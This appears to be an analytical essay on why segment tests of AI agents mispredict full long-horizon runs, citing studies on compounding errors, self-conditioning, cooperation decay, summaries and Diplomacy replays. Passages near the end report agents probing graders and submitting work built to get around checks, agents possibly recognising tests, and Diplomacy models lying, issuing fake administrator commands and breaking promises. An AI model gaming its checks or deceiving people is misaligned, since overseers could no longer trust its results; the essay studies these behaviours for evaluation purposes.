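Another approach is to leave the task whole and score its parts, as *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* does. Each run's score is a weighted average of its subtask results, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.95. Of the 782 runs, 6.4% passed, 30.8% scored below 0.05, and the remaining 62.8% fell in between. Runs scoring between 0.75 and 0.95 were nearly twice as common as passes.

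Arithmetic alone can explain why an agent has a high partial score but few complete passes. An agent that passes each of four independent subtasks 80% of the time has an average score of 0.80, but it completes all four only 41% of the time because the four success rates multiply.

Partial credit is more informative when testers also record how each run ended. By the benchmark's count, 79% of the unsolved runs ended because the agent reached the time limit, usually 90 minutes, while it was still working. Each model's average score on these runs was between 0.10 and 0.35, so most were far from finished. In another 19%, the agent stopped by itself, and 14 of those runs scored at least 0.75. On one legal task, seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left, apparently treating the task as finished.

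The paper concludes that agents can carry out many correct steps but cannot turn them into a finished product in time. The timeouts support only part of this. An agent may run out of time because it plans its time badly or because each step is too hard for it, and the benchmark doesn't test the steps separately. Its developers also adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro within an hour and a half, so the many timeouts aren't surprising.

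The timeouts expose a weakness in the product baseline. Suppose a task has three stages, each of which takes an agent 40 minutes. If a tester allows 90 minutes for each stage, the agent passes all three every time, and the baseline predicts 100% success on the whole task. If the tester allows 90 minutes for the whole task, the agent never finishes, because it needs 120. It fails only because it has a third of the total time allowed in the segment tests. The stages are no harder, and the agent has made no mistakes that could affect later stages.

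## Continuing from one's own earlier work

In a full run, an agent has to continue from its own earlier work, including any mistakes, which a test with a clean start leaves out. Suppose the pump buyer tends to omit the seal material from its specifications. When it does so in a full run, it enters the price talks with an incomplete specification, and the supplier can quote for the cheapest seal. A tester who starts the price talks from a complete specification will never see this, however often she repeats the test.

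Continuing from its own work can also help an agent, because it may find its own notes easier to follow than a stranger's. To find out which effect is larger, a tester has to compare how the agent behaves when it starts from its own work and when it starts from someone else's.

### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Researchers who train robots met this problem before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates a task, and a program learns to choose the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. Developers can measure how often the program errs in those situations. But when it drives a car by itself, one steering error may take it to the edge of the road, where the expert never went and it has nothing to imitate.

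Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which they credit to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell:

cost of the program's run ≤ cost of the expert's run + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, ε is the program's error rate in the situations the expert encounters, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1. The limit grows with the square of T.

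To see where the square comes from, suppose an agent errs once in 1,000 steps while it is on the expert's path, and at every step once it has left it. A tester who measured the error rate on the expert's path would expect 0.1 errors in a run of 100 steps. The true average is 4.9, because every step after the first error is also an error. In a run of 200 steps, she would expect 0.2 errors, and the true average is 18.8. Doubling the length roughly doubles both the chance that the agent leaves the path and the average number of steps it gets wrong after leaving.

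The cost of errors grows more slowly if they are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues show that if an expert who took over after any wrong action could keep the extra cost to at most u, the total extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. Here ε is the program's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, which a test on the expert's path doesn't measure. To train the program for those situations, they let it act, ask the expert what he would have done in the situations it reached, and add his answers to the training data.

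Both formulas describe the worst case. A language model has learned from far more than one expert's path and may know how to recover from a mistake. In most agent tasks, an agent can also act differently from the expert without making an error. Experiments are needed to measure how much worse such agents do when they continue from their own earlier work.

### Bugs fixed one after another

ChainSWE, the benchmark of linked software bugs, makes this comparison directly. Jin and colleagues assembled 100 chains with 304 bugs from 54 Python projects. The bugs in each chain, nearly always three, involve overlapping code and appear in the order the original developers fixed them. Seven models worked through the chains in three modes. In the first, they started each bug from the developers' code. In the second, they continued from their own code, but in a new conversation. In the third, they also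 kept the old conversation, which made little difference on average.

The first two modes differ only in the code, so comparing them isolates the effect of inherited state. The fall from 58.9% of bugs to 36.5% is an average over 21 combinations of model and history management, and every one of the 21 got worse. Averaging the published results for each model over the chains of three gives these success rates:

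| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' code | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| Agent's own code | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% |

At the first bug, the agent has not changed anything yet, so the two modes are identical and the difference of 0.4 points is due to chance. The success rate from clean starts rises along the chain, so the later bugs are not harder in themselves. The whole loss occurs when agents build on their own repairs, and it is largest at the third bug.

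The size of the loss is less certain than its direction, because the paper's tables conflict. The overall loss is 22.4 points, but when an appendix divides the results by the dataset each chain came from, the six groups show losses of only 2.0 to 9.9 points, and no weighted average of those can be 22.4. Dividing the results by how old each bug was when the model came out, the same appendix shows losses of 4.3 to 7.8 points. Unless the appendix counts something different, the true loss could be nearer to 7 points than to 22. The calculations below use the main results.

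### Why complete chains were almost as common

The share of chains in which agents fixed every bug fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. This is compatible with the large loss per bug because agents in these chains always built on fixes that had passed their tests, so they rarely had to cope with damage from earlier fixes.

Most of the lost fixes were in chains where the agent had failed at least once even from clean starts. The loss of 22.4 points is about 68 of 304 bugs. If the 17 chains that succeeded on the agent's own code were among the 20 that succeeded from clean starts, the three lost chains account for only about nine of those bugs, and the other 59 or so were in chains that had failed either way. Another failure in such a chain lowers the success rate per bug but not the rate per chain.

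The third bugs show the same pattern. When agents continued from their own code, they fixed the third bug in about 22 of 100 chains, and in about 17 of those they had fixed everything else too. They therefore fixed it in only about five of the 83 incomplete chains, compared with about 45 of the 80 incomplete chains from clean starts. Once something had gone wrong in a chain built on their own code, agents rarely got a later fix to pass.

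The way Jin and colleagues chose the chains probably makes the rate per chain less sensitive to inherited damage. They kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of its bugs from clean starts. A chain of three could therefore contain at most one bug that Qwen failed to fix, which spreads the hard bugs over many chains. If every chain had two easy bugs and one impossible bug, agents would fix 67% of the bugs from clean starts but complete no chains. Inherited damage could then stop them from fixing the easy bugs too, and the rate per chain would still be zero. The small fall from 20.0% to 17.0% is therefore not evidence that inherited damage is harmless.

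### How many failures the agents inherited

Jin and colleagues also tried to count the inherited failures individually. They took second and third bugs that a model had failed to fix on its own code and checked whether the same model had fixed them from a clean start. It had in 318 of 663 cases (48%), and they attribute the failures on its own code in all 318 to the agent's earlier work.

These counts don't fit the success rates either. The rates imply about 900 later failures in the runs concerned, including at least 440 where the clean start had succeeded. So the 663 cases seem to be only some of the failures.

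A more general objection is that an agent may fail on a second attempt at the same bug even if nothing has changed. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that develop websites, compares two identical runs of one model with its randomness setting at zero. The result changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). For a second model, the share was 12.7%. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted 32 coding scenarios five times each and had mixed results on 16.

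If ChainSWE's results vary as much as those in *WatchPoint*, and half of the changes are from pass to fail, then about 6% of the later bugs would pass from a clean start and fail in the other mode by chance. Seven models attempted two later bugs in each of 97 chains, for a total of 1,358 attempts, so chance would produce about 80 apparent inherited failures, a quarter of the 318. Jin and colleagues could measure how often this happens by chance in their own data by counting the first bugs that passed in one mode and failed in the other, because only chance can make the two modes' results differ on those bugs.

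Luck inflates this count much more than it affects the averages, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examines 60,000 runs on a well-known set of software bugs and finds that a model's overall score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the tester picks. An average fall of 22 points across 21 combinations is far larger than that.

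The way Jin and colleagues selected chains may also contribute to the gap. They kept only bugs that Qwen could fix on the developers' code, and didn't require that anyone could fix them on a different version. Qwen is not one of the seven tested models, so its lucky successes don't directly raise their clean-start scores. But the filter favours bugs for which the developers' code is a good starting point, and the gap might be smaller for bugs chosen without this filter.

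A clean start also gives the agent information that issue descriptions can leave out. In a chain from the medical-imaging project MONAI, the developers changed five files to fix one bug, but the issue description mentioned only two. The agent edited those two, and a test for a later bug then failed because it relied on the changes to the other three. From a clean start, the agent would have found those changes already in place. Among the inherited failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, the agent had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. They judge this against the developers' repair, however, and acknowledge that some tests check for things no issue description mentioned, so an agent can do everything described in the first issue and still fail the second.

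Some of the later failures may also be earlier failures counted again. To pass, a fix must satisfy its own tests and every test that already passed in the developers' version before that fix. Those older tests can include the ones for the previous bug. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to the second bug by writing a script that reproduced the problem, and left the faulty code unchanged. Its attempt at the third bug then failed several "previously passing" tests. The model may have fixed the third bug correctly and failed only because the second was still there. This is still a failure for anyone using the software, but it doesn't show that the agent is worse at fixing bugs when it works on its own code.

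### New features and accumulating regressions

Deng and colleagues compared the same two starting points on larger pieces of work. Their benchmark, SWE-Milestone, follows seven open-source projects from one release to a later one and divides the changes into 98 milestones, such as upgrading a library. The projects' developers changed an average of 570 lines of code per milestone. In the separate tests, the agent starts each milestone with the project as it should be at that point. In continuous work, the agent uses one copy of the project throughout and receives new milestones as it finishes the ones they depend on.

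Leading models scored above 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous work was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The drop was steepest on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents in continuous work also kept one long history across milestones, so unlike the first two modes of ChainSWE, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the code from that of the history.

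The score combines two measures:

recall = new tests passed ÷ new tests required

precision = (new tests passed + 1) ÷ (new tests passed + old tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An average milestone has about 17 new tests, which check the required changes, and 6,218 old ones, which check that everything else still works. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 62 old ones, or 1%, would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 18 ÷ 80, or 22.5%, and a score of 37%. An agent that passes 14 of the new tests and breaks no old ones would score 90%, although it hasn't finished the milestone.

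The score is therefore not a probability, so multiplying it over several milestones gives a meaningless number. The second agent could score 90% on every milestone and complete none. To calculate a product baseline or a horizon residual, a tester would need the share of milestones that agents complete in separate tests. In continuous work, Gemini 3 Pro completed the largest share, 13.37%. The two average scores can still be compared, because both cover the same milestones and would be about equal if continuing from earlier work made no difference.

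Deng and colleagues also tracked recall and precision during the runs. The agents kept passing new tests at a nearly steady rate, while cumulative precision soon levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can still add features late in a project but cannot stop regressions (failures in software that used to work) from accumulating. Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's own harness, averaged 56% recall and 38% precision.

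The regressions are real, but the score weights them heavily, as the agent that broke 1% of the old tests shows. A test that the agent breaks early and never repairs can also lower the score of later milestones, even if the agent makes no new mistakes. In Claude Opus 4.6's runs, inherited failures made up a growing share of the errors as the project went on. A falling score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agent's new work is getting worse.

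The high scores on separate milestones partly result from how Deng and colleagues built the benchmark. Annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone separately, looked at the tests it failed, and added whatever the description lacked. After several rounds, leading models reached 80% to 90%. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how agents would do with ordinary descriptions. But the revisions hardly explain the drop in continuous work, because agents received the same descriptions there. The first round of revisions changed the scores by only about 5 points, and the second by 2 at most.

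The two coding studies differ on which mistakes agents make most often. Deng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the original mistakes behind error events, and it attributed about 57% of the events to changes made in the right place but with faulty logic, rather than to missing or unnecessary changes. Jin and colleagues asked only whether the agent had changed too little or too much, so they had no category for faulty logic.

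Continuing from earlier work also saved effort at first. After an initial phase of exploration, agents in the first half of a project typically needed fewer turns than in separate tests of the same milestones, with the median falling to about 83% of the turns used in those tests, because they didn't have to explore the code again. Later, the effort rose as they tried to repair accumulated errors.

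### Web agents on recordings and on live sites

Some tests of agents that operate websites and phone apps use a recording of someone completing a task. At each step, the agent sees the recorded screen and the earlier recorded actions, then proposes the next action, earning credit if it matches the recording. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes this procedure for phone apps. The test continues with the next recorded screen whatever the agent proposes, so a wrong click doesn't affect later steps, whereas on a live website the agent would have to find its way back.

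Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many of the same systems in both ways in *GUI-Libra*. The GPT models in this table worked with UGround, a separate model that locates the button or field to click. GUI-Libra-8B is the largest model Yang and colleagues trained.

| System | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.6% | 26.8% |
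| GPT-5 with UGround | 47.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with UGround | 40.1% | 29.7% |

One column gives a rate per step and the other a rate per task, so the gap between them has no meaning by itself, but the rankings can be compared. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did better than GPT-4.1 on the recordings but completed less than half as many live tasks. For 13 systems with both figures, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.57. The correlation was at least 0.90 when Ndzomga predicted rankings from a selection of complete tasks.

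The recorded and live tests differed in more than the state the agents inherited. They used different sets of tasks, and live websites change. Two AI models judged the live runs, and their verdicts often differed. One marked GPT-4.1 as successful on 22.7% of the tasks and the other on 36.7%, although both scored it well above Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

Recorded tests also give no credit for a valid action that the person in the recording didn't take. An agent that opens a product page through the search box is marked wrong if the person used the menu, so a recorded test can underestimate the agent's ability. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent that completed 12% of tasks when it had to follow the recordings and 36% on live sites.

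Yang and colleagues combine both problems in one formula:

live success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − V)

H is the maximum number of steps, M is the share of recorded steps the agent matches, and V is the share on which it chooses a different but valid action. C measures how the screens the agent reaches differ from those in the recordings. It is the largest ratio, across all screens and steps, of the chance that the agent is on a given screen at a given step to that screen's share of the recordings.

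Suppose a task has ten steps, each on a different screen, and the agent never leaves the recorded path. Each screen makes up a tenth of the recordings, so C is 10. If the agent matches 60% of the recorded steps and chooses another valid action on 39.5% (V), the formula guarantees a live success rate of at least 50%. If V is only 35%, it guarantees nothing. The recorded score is 60% in both cases because it doesn't include V.

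C grows when the agent visits some screens more often than they appear in the recordings, which weakens the guarantee further. The formula also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, so it doesn't apply to an agent that clicks the wrong link and ends up on an unrecorded page.

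## How the record of earlier steps changes later choices

In ChainSWE, agents lost accuracy because of the code they inherited, and keeping the old conversation as well made little difference on average. In other tasks, the record of earlier steps changes what an agent does even when the state is the same. To measure this effect, a tester has to change only what the agent reads.

### A running total with mistakes in it

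*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the tester names a word, and the model adds the word's number to a running total and reports the result. If the first two words are "drive", worth 12, and "alone", worth −5, the correct answers are 12 and then 7.

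The main tests used four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All but the smallest model of each family were nearly perfect in the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so a small, constant error rate doesn't fully explain these failures. A model that stayed at 99% per turn would have an 86% chance of getting all 15 turns right.

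Sinha and colleagues mark a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so this decline doesn't come from counting old mistakes again. The models may have got worse because the record grew longer, or because it contained more of their own mistakes.

To separate the effect of a longer record from the effect of mistakes in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. In an invented example, a model is right 98% of the time at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after a record with no mistakes, and 70% at turn 100 after a record full of mistakes. The longer record then accounts for 8 percentage points of the loss, and the mistakes account for another 20.

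After a flawless record, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless record, but they also became less accurate as the record contained more mistakes.

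Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that developers train language models largely to predict how a text will continue, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another. The same tendency is useful when a user gives a model a few examples to imitate.

The scoring penalises a model for correcting an earlier mistake, because the true total then differs from the model's previous answer plus the new number. This is very unlikely to explain the results for models that answer directly. In a separate test, even the largest of these models could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn, so they could not have recalculated a total of 100 numbers.

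A segment test that starts at turn 100 with a flawless record would therefore overestimate how well these models do in a full run. Starting with an empty record would add a second error by also removing the effect of the record's length.

### When reasoning helps and when hiding the record helps

Developers have trained Qwen3 models in thinking mode, by trial and error, to reason in writing before they answer. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Ordinary models still became less accurate as the mistakes increased, even when asked to reason step by step.

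Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training rewards correct answers rather than likely text, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue a pattern. The reasoning from earlier turns is also deleted before each new turn, so the model may consider each turn more independently.

They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. This is puzzling, because a model has to get the previous total from somewhere. If it added up all the words again, it would get the true total, which their definition counts as wrong whenever the previous answer in the record was wrong. The stable scores show that the mistakes did no harm, but not how the models avoided it.

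Gemma3-12B also stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, because the last total contains everything it needs from the earlier ones. But a pump buyer that could see only its latest e-mails might forget what it had promised in the first one.

Asking models to check their earlier work was less successful. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made mistakes in the checks.

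Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks to see how common the problem is in less artificial tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which asks research questions, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. They looked mainly for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know the correct action, so a clean record would not have prevented all of these failures.

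### Records of cooperation and betrayal

An old mistake in a running total gives an agent no information about the next word in the dictionary, but the record of a negotiation is evidence about the other party, and the agent often has good reason to act on it.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. The researchers told the models that each round would very probably be followed by another, and varied how many past rounds the models could read, from none to 80. The rules and payoffs were the same in every round, so earlier rounds could affect later choices only through the record.

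These are the shares of cooperative choices in the trust game when the models reasoned before choosing:

| Model | Last 2 rounds visible | Last 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% |

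Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as ones where a longer record eroded cooperation. In the other ten, the models nearly always cooperated. The size of the drop varied widely among the 18. Mistral-7B lost only 3 points in the trust game, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 85.

The table doesn't show whether cooperation fell because the record was longer or because of what it contained. If a game turns hostile early, an 80-round record contains dozens of betrayals, while a two-round record contains at most two. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The recovery was smaller when they left more real rounds in the record.

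So the content of the record mattered even when its length stayed the same. The models' reaction isn't necessarily a defect, since a player who reads the record has good reason to trust a partner who cooperated 78 times and to distrust one who betrayed her 78 times.

The experiment also measures more than the record's effect on one choice, because once the false record leads the players to cooperate, the two real rounds they can see also show cooperation, which encourages more of it. To measure the effect on a single choice, a tester would stop the game at one round, show some copies of the model the real record and others the false one, and compare only their next moves.

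In another comparison, two players took part in the same rounds, but one could see only two rounds and the other could see 80. The player with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 points for Llama-4-Scout-17B in the trust game. Differences in their partners' behavior can't easily explain the gap, because the player with the shorter record had the less cooperative partner.

Shortening the record to save money can mislead a tester. If she starts GPT-OSS-120B late in a trust game and shows it only the last two rounds, she may see it cooperate when it would be hostile in a full run with a long memory.

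### Reasoning can make the record matter more

Written reasoning often worsened the loss of cooperation. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 rounds of the trust game, it cooperated 6.9% of the time if it reasoned first and 100% of the time if it had to answer at once. Liu and colleagues observe that the models often used their reasoning to list past betrayals, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

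This is one of the largest gaps in the study, because Liu and colleagues picked the game that affected each model most. Their full results are more mixed. In the public-goods game, Gemma-3-12B without reasoning earned the no-cooperation payoff at all but one record length, and it did better with reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B lost most of its cooperation in the trust game even without reasoning. Its average reward, weighted towards early rounds, fell from 9.91 to 4.38 as the visible record grew from two rounds to 80.

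Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from the effects of a bad record when they were adding numbers, but it made Llama-3.3-70B more sensitive to one in the trust game. The tasks may explain the difference. Old mistakes don't help a model work out the next sum, but a person's past behavior does help it decide whether to trust them. The kind of reasoning may matter too, since Llama-3.3-70B reasoned only because the prompt told it to, and prompted reasoning did not protect models in the adding task either. Testers can't assume that reasoning before acting makes an agent less sensitive to its history.

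Liu and colleagues suspect that the affected models stop thinking about the future. As the record grew, words about trust and working together became rarer in the models' reasoning, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. To test this, they trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public-goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the trained model cooperated more in all four games, by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points.

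A simpler explanation for this result is that the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. Liu and colleagues did not select the training examples by the choice made, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Training also raised the model's cooperation rate in the trust game from 37.8% to 92.1% when it could see only two rounds and so had little history to overcome.

### Summaries in the middle of a run

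Long runs produce more text than a context window can hold. Many harnesses therefore replace the older part of the record with a summary, which is called compaction.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 large software projects, such as rewriting Kubernetes in another programming language. The 1,300 runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens each. In the Terminus 2 harness, none of the 71 runs with a mid-run summary passed, compared with 8.9% of runs without one.

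Luck is an unlikely explanation. If each of the 71 runs had had an 8.9% chance of passing, about six would have passed, and the chance of none passing would have been roughly one in 750. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which repeated attempts at the same task are not, but the gap is still large.

When runs fail after their record is summarised, the summary may not be the cause. A harness summarises the record only when a run has become long, and runs often become long because they are going badly. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 10 find the right approach and pass quickly, 20 give up early, and 70 pursue a wrong idea until the context window is full. All 70 fail after the summary, but they would have failed with the full record too.

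Other results in the study fit this account. On a task to convert a robot-control model to different software, the median failed run used 9.0 million tokens and the median successful run used 2.2 million. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs of each task by tokens used, the fifth that used the fewest passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Some agents also got stuck, filling their context windows without getting closer to a solution. One made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Among runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the pass rate was 41.9% for those with the shortest streaks of repeated calls and 3.2% for those with the longest.

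The comparison may also reflect differences between models. The seven models in Terminus 2 had context windows ranging from 197,000 to 1 million tokens. Models with smaller windows need summaries sooner, and if they are also worse at programming, they will account for many of the failed runs that included summaries.

Peng and colleagues use this result as an example of a correlation that only a controlled experiment could explain. A tester could pause runs while the full record still fits in the context window and make several copies of each. All copies would have the same files and remaining budget, but some would continue with the full record and others with a summary. If the copies with summaries failed more often, the summaries would be the cause.

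Peng and colleagues point out that even then, the experiment would measure only the total effect of summarising. A summary can do harm and good at once. For the pump buyer, it might keep the $45 price but drop the supplier's remark that only one factory makes the seal. It might also remove old mistakes that the agent would otherwise repeat, as the short window did for Gemma3-12B.

A segment test that is too short to trigger a summary can't detect either effect. Testers also can't assume that the same model will accumulate the same history in another harness. Claude Opus 4.7 used a median of 4.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. Desai and colleagues attribute most of the tokens in long runs to harnesses resending the accumulated record with every model call.

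### Transcripts the agent did not write

A recorded transcript can give an agent a history that another model or the tester wrote. In the adding task and the trust game, the models read records of answers they had not given and rounds they had not played. The results suggest that such a transcript can change behaviour in several ways, even when the state is exactly right.

The quality of the earlier turns can affect the later ones. An agent prone to self-conditioning will look more reliable than it is if the tester writes a flawless first half, and may look less reliable than it is if she takes the first half from a weaker model. The test predicts how the agent behaves in full runs only if the mistakes in the first half resemble those the agent would have made.

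What a transcript leaves out can also affect later choices. When Sinha and colleagues removed the written reasoning from earlier turns, models prompted to reason step by step stopped reasoning altogether. The record now showed only answers, and the models continued in that style. A tester who saves only the messages and tool calls from a run could likewise end up testing an agent that no longer reasons before it acts. Models trained to reason without seeing their earlier reasoning, such as Qwen3 in thinking mode, don't have this problem. The safest transcript therefore contains exactly what the agent's own harness would have kept.

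Editing a transcript can also introduce contradictions. If the tester changes an answer but leaves the reasoning that led to it, the agent might read, for example, a calculation that ends in 7 followed by the answer 12. Sinha and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their experiment by using a program to generate reasoning that matched the answers. Accuracy still fell as the share of mistakes in the transcript rose, so contradictions were probably not the main cause of the decline.

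It is harder to tell whether an agent notices that someone else wrote the record of its earlier steps. The players in the trust game changed their behaviour when the record changed, which shows that they used the false rounds but not that they believed them. A list of moves also offers few clues, because a cooperative move looks the same whoever made it. An e-mail has a style, and the pump buyer might recognise that it would never have opened with a threat. Asking the agent beforehand whether it wrote the e-mails would raise the suspicion the tester wants to measure. She can instead ask after it has chosen, or ask separate copies.

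An agent might also behave differently because it suspects that the whole situation is a test. The software projects give indirect evidence that some agents pay attention to how they will be graded. Desai and colleagues found that agents took at least one step towards cheating in 13.8% of runs, for example by probing the program that would check their work. In 10.2% of runs they submitted work designed to get around the checks, although none of these attempts passed. The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

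Most of the tasks supplied visible tests for the agents to use, so the agents did not have to guess that checks existed. The figures therefore show that some agents will exploit grading they know about, but not that they can recognise a disguised test. Desai and colleagues also caution that they could not detect an agent that inferred it was in a benchmark and changed its behaviour without leaving a trace.

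A tester can check whether it matters who wrote a transcript by starting copies of the agent from the same state with different transcripts. One group continues from the agent's own transcript, and the other from one in which a different model reached that state. If both groups make each choice about equally often, the other model's transcripts are probably adequate for testing that decision. If the groups differ, the cause could be the other model's mistakes, its style or the agent's suspicion of the transcript. Correcting the mistakes while keeping the style would help show whether the mistakes are responsible.

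An agent may still suspect that it is being tested when the test continues from its own transcript. If the original run used a simulated supplier, the agent may have recognized the simulation before the tester's starting point, and every copy that continues from there sees the same clues.

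## Negotiations tested one phase at a time

A negotiator enters each phase with more than a draft contract. Suppose the agent buying pumps is about to settle the delivery date, having promised during the price talks to let the supplier choose the week. The supplier has seen whether the agent keeps its word, and the agent has formed a view of how badly the supplier needs the sale. Another supplier's quote expires on Friday, and the manufacturer needs the pumps in six weeks. Any of this can change what the agent should do next, but a test that starts with the delivery talks includes only the details the tester supplies.

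| What carries over | Where it is in a full run | When a phase test keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | E-mails and the agent's notes | If the tester restores both |
| Reputation | The other side's memory | If the other side has the same record and reacts to it |
| Beliefs about the other side | The agent's notes, or the e-mails that support them | If the agent can still see the evidence |
| Outside options | The state, such as rival quotes | If the agent can still use them |
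| Time left | The state and the instructions | If the tester gives the real deadline, not the end of the phase |

Reputation is the easiest of these to leave out of a test. A tester can restore all the pump buyer's files and still pair the buyer with a simulated supplier that has never dealt with it.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players, each running a European power, exchange private messages and then secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, which take effect at the same time. Promises aren't binding. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes software in which a model doesn't see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders. It relies on its own earlier summary of what matters, along with its goals and a label for every other player, from "Enemy" to "Ally". It also sees past orders, its private diary and the year the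 game ends. An exact replay has to restore all of this information for all seven players.

### Replaying one phase of Diplomacy

The researchers call their phase replays Critical State Analysis. Each replay is short, so 120 of them use about as many tokens as one and a half complete games.

One experiment tested which prompts would help Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, write orders that succeed. The model played all seven powers. Three changes helped, and they worked best together: adding a short list of possible moves, explaining with 12 examples how one unit supports another, and leaving out the record of past orders.

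The last of these changes could hurt an agent in a complete game. Past orders show who attacked whom and who kept a promise. An agent that doesn't see them may write better orders but be easier to betray, and a test that ends with the current orders can't detect that weakness.

The other experiment tested persuasion. The researchers set up a board on which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and gave Turkey one round of talks to change that. In each trial, they told it to use one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's command. Mistral-Small played the other six powers, and each method got 20 trials. An attempt succeeded if another power changed its label for Turkey from "Enemy" to anything better. The fake command succeeded 31% of the time, and lies succeeded 11% of the time. Apologies and lies did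 much better than reason, empathy or fairness.

The researchers did not measure any of these effects in complete games. They do report that Devstral-Small won nine of ten complete games as France with prompts that pushed it to attack more, up from three of ten. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. But they give no forecast from phase tests for those prompts, so we can't tell whether such tests would have predicted the improvement.

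To check the first experiment, they could play complete games with the old and new prompts against the same opponents. They could then compare the gain in successful orders with the gain in the replays, and see whether final scores also improved. Leaving out past orders might increase successful orders as much as it did in the replays without improving final scores.

To check the persuasion results, the researchers could first let the replays continue for a few game years and count the attacks on Turkey under each method. They would also need games in which Turkey reached this position through its own play, because a Turkey that made six enemies by breaking promises may find that nobody believes its apologies. These checks would be affordable with small models. According to the paper, 120 replays cost under $10, and 20 complete games with Mistral-Small cost $15.

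### Promises and the orders that follow

The persuasion test recorded how the other powers labelled Turkey, but not the orders they then gave their armies. Evidence from complete games suggests this difference matters. In the same paper, the researchers tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in the messages, and another judged whether the next orders kept them.

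On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of promise. All four models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack and 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay out of a conflict. A tester who stops after the talks and counts agreements will therefore overestimate how much the players help each other.

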